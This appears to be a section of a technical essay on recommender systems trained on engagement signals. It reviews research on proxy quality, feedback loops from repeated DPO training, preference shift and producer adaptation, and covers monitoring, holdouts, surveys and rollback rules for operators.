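The model assumes that the items in a session are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that users correctly foresee how much time they will waste. It also assumes that the platform has good intentions, so the harm comes entirely from misreading users' behaviour. It doesn't show how often real platforms are in the harmful range.

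Retention, the tendency of users to come back, is a better guide than session length in this model, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. But the user keeps coming back until utility reaches zero, so retention wouldn't change if utility fell from 5 to 1. On a real platform, users have different alternatives, and some would leave before utility reached zero.

### Working back from behaviour to value

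If some clicks are worth more than others, a platform could try to estimate what each kind of behaviour indicates about value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) did this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* for recommendations that Twitter (now X) sent as notifications. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and link it to logged behaviour through an anchor, a form of feedback whose meaning seems clear. Their anchor is the "See less often" button, which they assume nobody presses on a notification they value.

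It follows that, for any behaviour,

The probability that a user did not value a notification, given their behaviour, equals the share of users who press the button after that behaviour divided by the share who would press it after that behaviour if they did not value the notification.

Suppose 1.4% of users who click a notification then press the button, and 4% of clickers who didn't value the notification would press it. The probability that a user who clicked didn't value the notification is 1.4/4 = 0.35, so the probability that they valued it is 0.65.

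The second percentage is hard to estimate because nobody observes it directly. Users often click a notification to find out what it is, and only then press the button. If an engineer ignored this and used a general rate of 2%, the estimate would fall to 1 − 1.4/2 = 0.30, and a click would look like a sign of dislike. Milli, Belli and Hardt had this problem with real data. When their model left out the effect of clicking on pressing the button, it gave a clicked notification a 0.316 probability of having value, below the 0.5 they assumed before observing any behaviour. When they included the effect, the probability was 0.652 for a click, 0.772 for watching a video, 0.836 for following a link and 0.932 for replying.

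The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- The chance of pressing the button depends on value, whatever else the user has done.
- Pressing the button doesn't cause any of the other behaviours.
- Once a user has pressed it, the behaviours that led up to it provide no further information about value.

Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated the missing rates by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with those its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this step heuristic and warn that it needs care.

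Such an estimate could replace clicks as the training reward. In the opening example, accurate estimates of 1.0 and 0.5 would make the model choose A. Engineers can also update the estimates as behaviour changes. For instance, watching a video presumably became weaker evidence of value once Twitter began to play videos automatically. But there is little evidence that the estimates are right. Milli, Belli and Hardt mainly checked that the estimates ranked the behaviours in a sensible order, and didn't compare them with what users said they valued. The high estimate for replies is especially doubtful, since people also reply to posts that make them angry.

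### The case for engagement signals

Platforms have good reasons to keep using engagement, and one is that it supplies more data than explicit signals do. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Most platforms said that only a few percent of users ever use ranking controls, apart from following accounts. At Facebook, people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Next-token training needs at least one target for each history, and explicit signals are far too rare to provide one.

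Abundant signals are also harder to fake. A small coordinated group can dominate the data from a button that few other people press, but it would need far more activity to shift a model trained on watch time from the whole platform. Cunningham and colleagues say that users report and block content strategically. People game engagement too, so the advantage is only relative.

The strongest argument for engagement ranking is that it keeps users coming back, which they would be unlikely to do if they got nothing from it. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spend less time on the platform and are more likely to leave. In 2020, an experiment with near-chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a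 day.

However, these experiments compared engagement-based ranking with almost no ranking, so they don't show that engagement works better than other signals. The normal feeds also had quality filters and many other adjustments, which may explain part of the difference. In the 2020 experiment, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 70%, because it lacked many of these filters.

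Some kinds of engagement predict retention better than others. Workshop participants thought that long comments, bookmarks and follows were worth more than quick reactions. Finding the best weights is hard because it would take many large, long experiments, and ordinary logs mix the effect of a click with differences between users who click and users who don't. Teams inside a platform may also pursue short-run engagement because, as Cunningham notes in *Ranking by Engagement*, they often have targets for it.

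### What YouTube and Facebook changed

Both companies have changed what they optimise after finding problems with a signal. Most of the public record comes from executives and leaked documents, which Cunningham and colleagues collected, so it lacks many details that a published experiment would give.

In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell at first and that retention rose in the long run. Watch time also had faults. When YouTube later gave a lower score to videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

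Facebook found a similar reversal when it removed some of its quality measures, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. In both cases, an ordinary test of one or two weeks would have made the worse feed look better.

In 2018, Facebook reorganised its feed around "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to activity between people, such as comments. Compared with users who kept the old ranking, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. By 2021, Facebook had decided that comments and shares were a poor guide for political posts and stopped giving weight to predictions of either.

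Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Two Pinterest employees, quoted by MediaPost, wrote that optimising purely for engagement can surface low-quality or even harmful content.

An engineer can't easily tell whether clicks conflict with quality by correlating the two in the log. Suppose they are unrelated across the catalogue, and the feed shows only items that score high on at least one of them. Every item on the feed with a low click rate then has high quality, while only half of those with a high click rate do. Selection alone therefore creates a negative correlation in the log. Workshop participants nevertheless believed the conflict was real and often large, particularly for political and health content.

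### Comparing feeds with what users say they want

The clearest outside test concerns Twitter. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study that appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, recruited 806 US users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels to show which list they came from. The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological lists in standard deviations:

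| Measure | Ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet expresses hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked list overall, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted, but not much, given that the alternative was just the latest tweets. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than no ranking. The engagement-based feed barely improved stated preference, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that it increased time on the platform.

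The researchers then built a third list from the same tweets, using the ten that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Users' stated preferences are therefore another proxy for what a platform values, and ranking by them would only partly help a platform that hopes to reduce hostility.

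The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and rating 20 tweets in a survey is unlike scrolling past them. The list of preferred tweets also came from a pool of only about 20, half of them taken from the engagement ranking.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares X's feed with users' broader values. The researchers recruited 715 US users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label posts for 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal security, and compared the labels with how each participant ranked the same values. Posts from accounts that participants followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.302. The values that X's ranking amplified within those posts had a correlation of −0.150 with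 participants' own values. This correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a second study.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are part of the cause. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well. For Democrats, the correlation for replies was slightly negative (−0.07). In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts they disagree with, a heavy weight on replies would show them more such posts.

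That explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment. The engagement data came from only 149 participants, who made 961 likes, reposts and replies, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. Someone may also be glad to read an opponent's argument, so a mismatch in values isn't the same as dissatisfaction. But the finding is one more reason to doubt the 0.932 that the notification model assigned to replies.

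### Training on a log the model helped to create

All these comparisons look at a feed at one moment or over a few months. A live recommender trains again and again, and its own recommendations supply the next round's data. Suppose that the platform in the opening example starts by showing A and B equally often. After each round it trains a new model on the latest clicks, then shows each type in proportion to the model's probability for it. B gets 100 clicks for every 80 that A would get from the same number of impressions, so the ratio of B to A grows by a factor of 1.25 per round:

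| Rounds of training | Share of impressions for B | Clicks per 1,000 | Value per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90 | 65 |
| 5 | 75% | 95 | 57 |
| 10 | 90% | 98 | 53 |

Clicks rise in every round while value falls. If producers have also lowered B's value per click to 0.3 by the tenth round, total value is 35. This would happen faster on a platform that showed only the top-ranked type, because B would get every impression after one round and the log would gain no new data about A.

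Dividing clicks by impressions corrects for exposure bias, so B's lead stays at 1.25 to 1 instead of compounding. The model still doesn't choose A, because it is still trained on the wrong signal, click rate, and B's is higher.

### Producers respond to the ranking

The fall from 0.5 to 0.3 in the opening example is an assumption, but producers do adapt to what platforms reward. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States ran a substantial share of the most popular US pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most of these people were in Kosovo and Macedonia, and their main tactic was to copy posts that already had high engagement. In 2021 and 2022, between 60% and 80% of the posts on Facebook's lists of its most viewed content failed basic checks, for reasons such as an anonymous account or unoriginal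 material.

These cases show that producers benefited from copying, but not how much the average value of a click fell or how much better the content would have been under another ranking. Measuring these effects would require an experiment on producers, and the usual test splits only users into groups.

A user-level test also predicts the effect poorly. If 1% of users get a ranking that favours B, producers have little reason to respond, so the test would record a value of 50 even if it measured value directly. The fall to 30 would come only after the platform launched the ranking for everyone. A group of users who kept the old ranking would then still see mostly A, which would reveal the gap, provided the producers of A had not left.

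### Recommendations can change what users want

A recommender may also change users' tastes. Suppose somebody clicks on 10% of the horror films they are shown at first, and 15% after a month in which the platform recommended little else. The later log makes the month's recommendations look well chosen, but we can't tell from it whether the user discovered a real interest or just got used to what was there.

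Next-token training and DPO on logged pairs give a model no direct reward for changing its users, because each example scores only the current choice. A reinforcement learning system rewarded for total engagement over months does have that incentive, since users who become easier to please will click more later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found in simulations that the incentive can return even when each learner is trained only on immediate reward, if an outer loop repeatedly keeps the best-performing learners and copies their settings. A company that trains recommenders on immediate reward but keeps those with the best long-run engagement may be running a similar loop.

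In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes depend on what they see. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement moved these tastes in directions that made the users easier to serve. Penalising the recommenders for shifts outside those the designers considered safe reduced the effect while keeping much of the engagement. Both results depend on the rules the researchers gave their simulated users, so they show that the effect is possible but are little evidence of how large it is on a real platform.

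*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more and became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect, and the researchers detected no change in party attachment.

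The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, which plausibly explains the asymmetry. A chronological feed that comes after an algorithmic one therefore still reflects the algorithm's earlier choices. The same problem affects the Twitter comparison above, because its chronological baseline showed posts from accounts that users may have found through the ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that other work has not found lasting changes in beliefs. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, for instance, up to three months of chronological ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

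None of these experiments measured tastes for films, songs or products, where a recommender's influence could be larger or smaller. They also tested large production ranking systems, not generative recommenders trained with DPO.

### What a new reference model adds in each round

DPO has a built-in brake, the reference model, but OneRec replaces it with the latest model after each round. To see the effect separately from exposure, suppose that the platform compares A and B on equal terms in every round, and that users prefer B to A by 100 to 80. With perfect training and a beta of 1, DPO multiplies the reference model's ratio of B to A by 1.25. If the first reference model gives A and B equal probability, the results are:

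| Rounds of DPO | B's probability, fixed reference | B's probability, new reference each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 5 | 56% | 75% |
| 10 | 56% | 90% |

With a fixed reference, repeating the same evidence changes nothing, because one round is enough to balance the evidence against the penalty. With a new reference each round, the same evidence counts again every time. The model ends up exactly where it did with the feedback loop through the log, even though the platform here collected fair comparisons throughout. Both processes can operate at once on a live system.

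A higher beta only slows this down. With a beta of 5, the model still reaches 90% after 50 rounds if the signal keeps pointing the same way.

The KL penalty also stops being a useful warning, because an engineer who looked only at its value in each round would see small, seemingly harmless changes. Over the ten rounds in the table, the divergence between each model and its immediate predecessor is never more than about 0.006. The divergence between the last model and the first reference is 0.37, about eight times the sum of the ten per-round figures (0.045).

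Past errors then become harder to undo. Suppose that after ten rounds the platform adopts a better signal, which favours A by 80 to 50. Each round now shifts the ratio towards A by a factor of 1.6. But B starts with a lead of 9.3 to 1, so A needs five rounds to overtake it. If training restarted from the original reference model, A would be ahead after one round.

A fixed reference gives little probability to products or genres that were new or rare when it was trained, and DPO's optimal policy is proportional to that probability. If the catalogue or users' tastes have since changed, an old reference needlessly keeps the model from adapting. Updating the reference makes sense when there is separate evidence that the last round of training improved the model. OneRec's live gain in watch time is only weak evidence of improvement, because watch time is one of the signals that may not reflect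 what the platform values.

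## Choosing, monitoring and correcting the signal

An operator that doubts its training signal has to write down what it wants in a form it can measure, even if measuring it is slow or expensive. "Satisfaction" is too vague, because no result could show that a proxy for it had failed. "The share of users active on at least three days a week, two months from now" is specific enough, and so is "the share who say last night's videos were worth their time". The operator can then list faster measurements that might stand in for the target, such as saves, long views, quick exits or survey answers, and check which have worked before.

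### Testing proxies on past experiments

Past A/B tests, in which a platform randomly assigned users to two versions of its product, are better evidence than comparisons between users in the log. Each test gives one estimated effect on the proxy and one on the long-term outcome. Comparing users in the log is a poor check because people who like an app both click more and return more.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a new test and the true effect on the long-term outcome. This works out as

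quality = c / √(1 + v),

where c is the correlation between the true effects on the two measures across tests, and v is the variance of the proxy's measurement error divided by the variance of its true effects. Suppose return visits within a week have c = 0.9 but are noisy, with v = 8, while saves have c = 0.5 and v = 0.44. Return visits then have a quality of 0.30 and saves 0.42. In a test with ten times as many users, v is a tenth as large, and return visits win by 0.67 to 0.49. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test.

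An engineer can't find c by correlating the measured effects from old tests, because chance also moves the two measures together. For example, if one group happens to contain more people on holiday, that group will both click more and return more. In one simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects had a correlation of 0.2, while the noise had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance, so the raw correlation would be about 0.53. Their method fits a statistical model that separates the true effects from the noise. A simpler method is to split each test's users at random, then measure the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other.

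They applied the method to 307 tests from an industrial recommender, using three proxies that experts had picked. The agreement score counts tests in which the proxy and the long-term outcome both moved significantly in the same direction, subtracts those in which they moved in opposite directions, and scales the result:

| Proxy | Sensitivity | Agreement score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
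| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |
| Weighted combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |

Metric 3 was nearly useless, although experts had thought it relevant to long-term satisfaction. The combination was best, but 0.302 is still low. If effects follow a normal distribution around zero, the proxy points in the right direction in about 60% of tests, compared with 50% by chance. Statistically significant results are more reliable than that average, which includes many tests with tiny effects.

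The method assumes that future tests resemble past ones, and its designers warn that it may fail where conditions change quickly. Training a recommender on the proxy is such a change. In earlier tests, the proxy moved as a side effect of other improvements, whereas a model rewarded for the proxy may raise it in ways that no earlier test tried. A good score on past tests is a reason to try a signal, but the operator still has to measure the outcome after training.

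Sometimes the outcome can be measured during the test but is too noisy to decide the result. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) uses a weighted average of the effects on the proxy and the outcome for such cases at Netflix. In 15 tests with 50 variants, about 60% of variants had a significant effect on clicks, the proxy, but only 25% had one on plays, the outcome that mattered more. The best blend gave clicks 52% of the weight with five million users per group, the median size. It used clicks alone with fewer than about two million users per group, and gave plays about 90% of the weight with 25 million.

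Chou's simulations also show that a larger test doesn't fix an imperfect proxy. When decisions relied on the proxy alone, changes with no effect on the true outcome were approved more often as the sample grew, because a larger test detects real movements in the proxy that are unrelated to value.

### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins, started with a long list of proxies and moved on to live tests. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks. About 4% of them went on to be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers looked for behaviour on the day between these two periods that predicted the change.

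They expanded 174 measures of behaviour into about a thousand candidates and compared each user's rates of action with the same user's recent norm. For example, a user who normally sees 100 Pins and clicks 10 might today see 300 and click 24. The number of clicks has more than doubled, but the click rate has fallen from 10% to 8%. Using rates instead of counts changed several conclusions. Clicks and light browsing across many topics looked good as counts but bad as rates. Saves, deep engagement with varied topics, and exploring from one Pin to related ones looked good both ways.

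A model using these features achieved an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70. Given one user who became more active and one who did not, it scored the first higher 65% to 70% of the time. This is useful for discarding weak candidates, but the evidence is observational and comes from lightly active users, and Pinterest later used the rewards for everyone.

The argument for the rewards also relies on session length. People who had just opened and saved a Pin on the home feed averaged 7.80 further feed views, compared with 4.45 for people who were only on the home feed, and people returned sooner after longer sessions. But people who save something may have been more interested when they arrived, and a long session can also mean that someone stayed after they had had enough.

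The screening led to three families of reward:

- **Deeper sessions.** The recommended Pin earns credit for later actions such as saves and downloads, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. If the user opens a Pin, saves one, opens another and downloads one, and γ is 0.9, the reward is 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.63, because merely opening a Pin earns nothing.
- **Quick exits.** A Pin earns a penalty if the user opens it, leaves almost at once and does nothing of value afterwards.
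- **New interests.** A Pin earns a reward if the user engages with it and it is unlike every group of Pins the user has engaged with before.

For the first two, the ranking model predicts the reward alongside clicks and saves, and a weighted sum of the predictions determines the ranking. For new interests, training counts the relevant examples twice instead.

Each live test on the home feed used 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. "Core" users are the more regular ones:

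| Reward | Successful sessions, core | Successful sessions, non-core | Time spent, core | Time spent, non-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Quick exits | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

All these changes were statistically significant. However, a session counts as successful if it includes an action such as a save, search or click, so the measure overlaps with what the rewards encourage. The number of weekly active users is better evidence, because opening the app does not by itself trigger a reward. It rose by about 0.1% with the deeper-session reward, and by 0.11% when Pinterest used the same reward for notifications. These are small gains in retention, and Pinterest did not ask users in these tests whether their time was better spent.

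### Learning the signal from people's judgements

An operator can also ask people to compare user histories instead of guessing which behaviours matter. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) was an early proposal to do this. A judge sees two histories, for instance one from a user who visits more and more often and one from a user who gradually stops visiting, and picks the better one. A reward model then uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as DPO to learn a score for each recommendation, such that the preferred history has the higher total. This way, nobody has to decide how much a single video contributed to a user's return.

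In the experiments, however, a script made the comparisons, using session length and visit frequency. The evaluation, on logs from a short-video platform, scored the recommender by the same two measures. PrefRec beat the best alternative by 21% on session length and 55% on visit frequency, so a reward learned from comparisons can recover a known goal offline, but the experiments provide no evidence about human judgement.

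Large platforms have since used survey answers directly in ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey, shown in randomly chosen sessions, that asks users to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Meta weights the answers to correct for who was asked and who replied. A small model then learns to predict the answers from the main ranker's existing predictions and some added features, so a few answers can yield predictions for the whole catalogue.

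The old rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3%, so more than half the videos they classed as a match were not. The survey model reached 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches were still wrong. Meta uses the model's score to help choose candidates and as one input to the final ranking. In a test with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The improvement in ratings is expected, because they come from the kind of survey that trained the model. Retention would be stronger evidence, but Meta reports only that it improved and gives no figure.

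Kuaishou asks users "Are you satisfied with this video?", with the options "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of people respond, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. In ordinary training, so few answers would have little effect beside the behavioural data. The paper's system, EASQ, therefore gives the survey its own small set of weights and its own output network, then uses a DPO-style loss to pull the main ranker towards the preferences learned from the survey. The survey network replaces DPO's reference model but keeps learning.

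The survey question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who swipe away in disgust after two seconds never answer it. Li, He and colleagues support the survey's validity by showing that satisfied users also watch and like more than average. This makes random answers unlikely, but it can't show that the survey corrects misleading behavioural signals where the two conflict.

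Other work tries to choose better questions or correct for bias in the answers. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) tested whether a survey measure was linked to people returning, then used a model of that measure in the last ranking stage of a social media platform. It reports gains in engagement and retention and less exposure to low-quality content. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) adds a correction for biased satisfaction labels to both EASQ and an older ranker. In a seven-day test with 5% of traffic in each group, every measure improved significantly. The paper calls these measures satisfaction metrics, but all of them, including retention, watch time and likes, record behaviour.

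### Where the signal enters the system

An operator can use the same survey answer or downstream reward at several points in a recommender, and where they use it determines how quickly they can remove it. Suppose a user watched video X to the end but said they were dissatisfied with it, and left video Y halfway but saved it. Based on watch time, X is the preferred item in a DPO pair, but based on the survey, it is Y. The operator can correct the label quickly, but a model already trained on the wrong pair will still rank X above Y because the preference is in its weights.

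| Where the signal enters | What the operator changes if it is wrong | Retrain the recommender? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the final ranking score | The weight | No |
| Limit on the final list, such as a cap on one source | The limit | No |
| Reward applied during decoding | Its strength, or the reward model | No |
| Reward term in reinforcement learning | The reward, then the model | Yes |
| Preferred and rejected labels in DPO | The pairs, then the model | Yes, from a checkpoint that predates the bad pairs |

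If DPO changed only a separate set of added weights, the operator can switch them off and immediately recover the reference model. This is a good reason to keep those weights separate until the signal has proved reliable.

Retraining also depends on how quickly engineers can produce new labels. Pinterest's first system stored finished rewards in a table, so changing a reward's definition meant recomputing the table and every dataset built from it. Its second system stores each user's actions in order and calculates rewards as the training data loads. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues say this cut the time between having an idea and running an experiment from about three weeks to two days, and lengthened each training step by no more than 5%.

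Applying the reward at decoding avoids retraining the generator altogether. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*, start from the objective behind DPO, average reward minus a KL penalty, but solve it for one code at a time while the system writes an item's ID. Each possible code j gets the score

log P(j) + R(j)/β,

where P(j) is the generator's probability and R(j) is the log-odds of a good outcome, such as a click, according to a small reward model. In the earlier four-item example, the generator gave the first token a a probability of 0.6 and b 0.4. If the reward model predicts a 5% click rate after a and 10% after b, a beta of 1 changes the probabilities to 0.42 and 0.58, so b now leads. With a beta of 2 they are 0.51 and 0.49, and a stays just ahead.

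The reward acts before beam search drops an item, so it can keep items that re-ranking the finished list could not recover. Scoring every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Kuaishou's live system does this only for the first code and scores a smaller pool after that. The formula gives the best choice at each step, but those choices may not produce the best complete item.

Yang, Huang and colleagues compared the method with DPO and GRPO on Kuaishou's live-streaming data, where viewers can buy gifts for streamers. The hit rate covers 604 candidates, and the click and gift columns are model predictions:

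| Method | Hit rate | Predicted click rate | Predicted gift rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.8266 | 0.0544 | 0.00155 |
| DPO | 0.8209 | 0.0550 | 0.00156 |
| GRPO | 0.8233 | 0.0555 | 0.00157 |
| Decoding reward for clicks | 0.8229 | 0.0562 | 0.00157 |
| Decoding reward for gifts | 0.8237 | 0.0541 | 0.00164 |
| Decoding reward for several goals | 0.8356 | 0.0549 | 0.00162 |

Changing the reward changes the outcome as intended and requires no change to the generator. The advantage in accuracy is less clear. The paper reports that hit rate fell by 0.37% with the click reward and 0.40% with GRPO, but its scores imply a fall of 0.45% with the click reward. Only the combined reward beat the generator alone. In a two-week live test, the click reward raised the click rate by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69% compared with the deployed system. The test had no DPO or GRPO group, so it does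 not show which method serves users better.

If an operator finds a mistake in a reward applied at decoding, they can set that reward to zero the same day, although the generator's probabilities will still reflect the log it was trained on. An untested signal therefore belongs in the final score or the decoder. Training it into the weights makes more sense once it has proved reliable for some months, or if the extra computation at each request is too great.

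### Monitoring with measures the model never sees

Once a signal is used in training, it is no longer an independent check on that training. The operator therefore needs at least one measure that no model, engineer or weight search optimises.

The most useful tool is a holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old objective for many months. Two weeks is too short, since results at Facebook and YouTube have reversed after weeks or years. There is little guidance on how long a holdout should last. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), from a team that runs a news recommender, finds almost no published research on how long a change takes to have an effect or how long the effect lasts.

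The holdout model should keep training with the old objective, preferably on its own group's data. A completely frozen model is a poor holdout on its own, because it isn't trained on new items and so will look worse every month. But a small additional group with a frozen model helps separate signal drift from reward hacking.

Surveys can reach people whose behaviour says little, such as readers who scroll without clicking. The problem is the number of answers. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied and the operator wants to detect a fall to 59%, with an 80% chance of noticing a real fall and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of answers needed in each group is

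(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 0.01² ≈ 38,000.

At a 2% response rate, that takes 1.9 million prompts per group. If the platform surveys 0.5% of views, as Kuaishou does, sending that many prompts takes about 380 million views. A group of 100,000 people who each watch 100 videos a day would need 38 days. Detecting a fall of two points takes only a quarter as many answers, so the operator should decide in advance the smallest fall that matters. Repeated answers from the same person add less information than the formula assumes, so the test needs more answers than these figures suggest.

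Diversity counts are much easier to obtain, because they come from the recommender's own output. Counting the different items ranked first would have revealed the exposure collapse that hit rates did not show. Counting per user also helps, because a platform can show a wide range of items overall while giving each person only one kind. Pinterest's results suggest counting the topics in which people engage deeply, because brief contact with many topics was a bad sign. In its test of the reward for new interests, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%.

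The last check is to re-estimate the link between proxy and value as new tests finish. If a 1% rise in saves used to come with a 0.2-point increase in satisfaction but came with no increase in the last ten tests, saves have stopped working as a proxy for satisfaction, even if the model predicts them perfectly. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues argue that rewards derived from recent behaviour stay aligned as users change. Fresh labels do keep up with behaviour, but they will include more accidental saves if those become more common.

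### Halting, rolling back and relabelling

Overall figures initially concealed a fault in Pinterest's penalty for quick exits. The first version counted any visit to a Pin that lasted under one second as a quick exit, and the home feed's overall figures improved. Longer measurement then showed that engagement and retention were falling among less regular users, and that part of the home feed's gain had been drawn from other parts of the app. Less regular users decide faster, so the one-second rule penalised Pins in which they had a reasonable interest. Engineers relabelled the data with a half-second limit for these users and launched again. In a month-long test, the trends in daily and weekly active users were positive for both regular and less regular users.

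A two-week test that reported only averages would have approved the first version. The operator should therefore choose the user groups, the measures and the limits before launch. Reasonable rules would be:

| What the monitors show | Response |
|---|---|
| Invalid items, a surge in complaints or a sharp fall in the variety of items | Halt the launch and restore the previous model the same day |
| The proxy rises against the holdout while survey scores or retention fall | Stop training on the signal and roll back |
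| Results are good overall but bad for one large group | Halt expansion, relabel for that group and test again |
| The proxy tracks value less well, even for a frozen model | Estimate its value again, relabel and retrain |
| The labels are now right but the model keeps its old preferences | Restart from a reference model that predates the bad signal |
| The reference gives new items too little probability, and an independent measure shows that the latest model is better | Make the latest model the new reference |

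Frequent checks raise the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent checks at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one is 64%. Automatic rollback is best kept for large, fast changes, such as a burst of invalid items. Measures that change slowly, such as satisfaction, need a decision date set in advance or a stricter threshold.

Restoring an old model leaves the clicks that people made under the bad model in the log, and the next training run will learn from them unless engineers can identify them. Each logged recommendation should record the version of the model that made it and, if the system chose at random, the probability of showing that item. Engineers can then drop the data from the affected weeks or give it less weight. If the fault lies in how a reward scores particular items or users, a narrower repair such as per-item centring or AdaGRPO's tests may be enough.

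### Problems that remain

More survey answers reduce random error but not response bias. Suppose 60% of people in both groups are satisfied, and 2% of people answer the survey, except that dissatisfied people in the new group answer at a rate of 2.1%. Measured satisfaction in the new group is then 58.8%. This false drop of 1.2 points is larger than the one-point fall the survey was meant to detect. Weighting helps if the operator knows how people who reply differ from those who don't, but annoyance is hard to observe in people who don't reply. Meta still lists bias in who gets and answers its survey as a problem to solve.

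A survey also becomes easier to game once it affects ranking. Producers can ask viewers to tap "satisfied", and a model can learn which videos people rate generously right after watching. Someone may be satisfied with each of 60 videos and still regret the hour spent watching them. One safeguard is to train on one question and monitor with another, asked at a different time, such as the next day. The two answers will be related, so this mostly delays the problem.

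Long-term outcomes arrive too late to guide most decisions. If a holdout takes a year to show harm, the platform will often have stopped using the tested model ten months earlier. The holdout can still show whether the policy of optimising a certain signal has worked, even when it can't identify which release caused the harm.

Commercial pressure affects which proxies are tested. Pinterest chooses its ranking weights so that immediate engagement does not fall, a rule that would have excluded the policy of Besbes and colleagues, which gave up a little engagement for much more utility. An operator that can change the signal quickly can also misuse that control. At Kuaishou, the decoding reward for gifts raised predicted gifts by about 6% and lowered predicted clicks. An operator short of revenue could switch on that reward as easily as it could switch off a faulty one. Whoever has the authority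 to roll back a model should therefore not have a revenue target that depends on keeping it.
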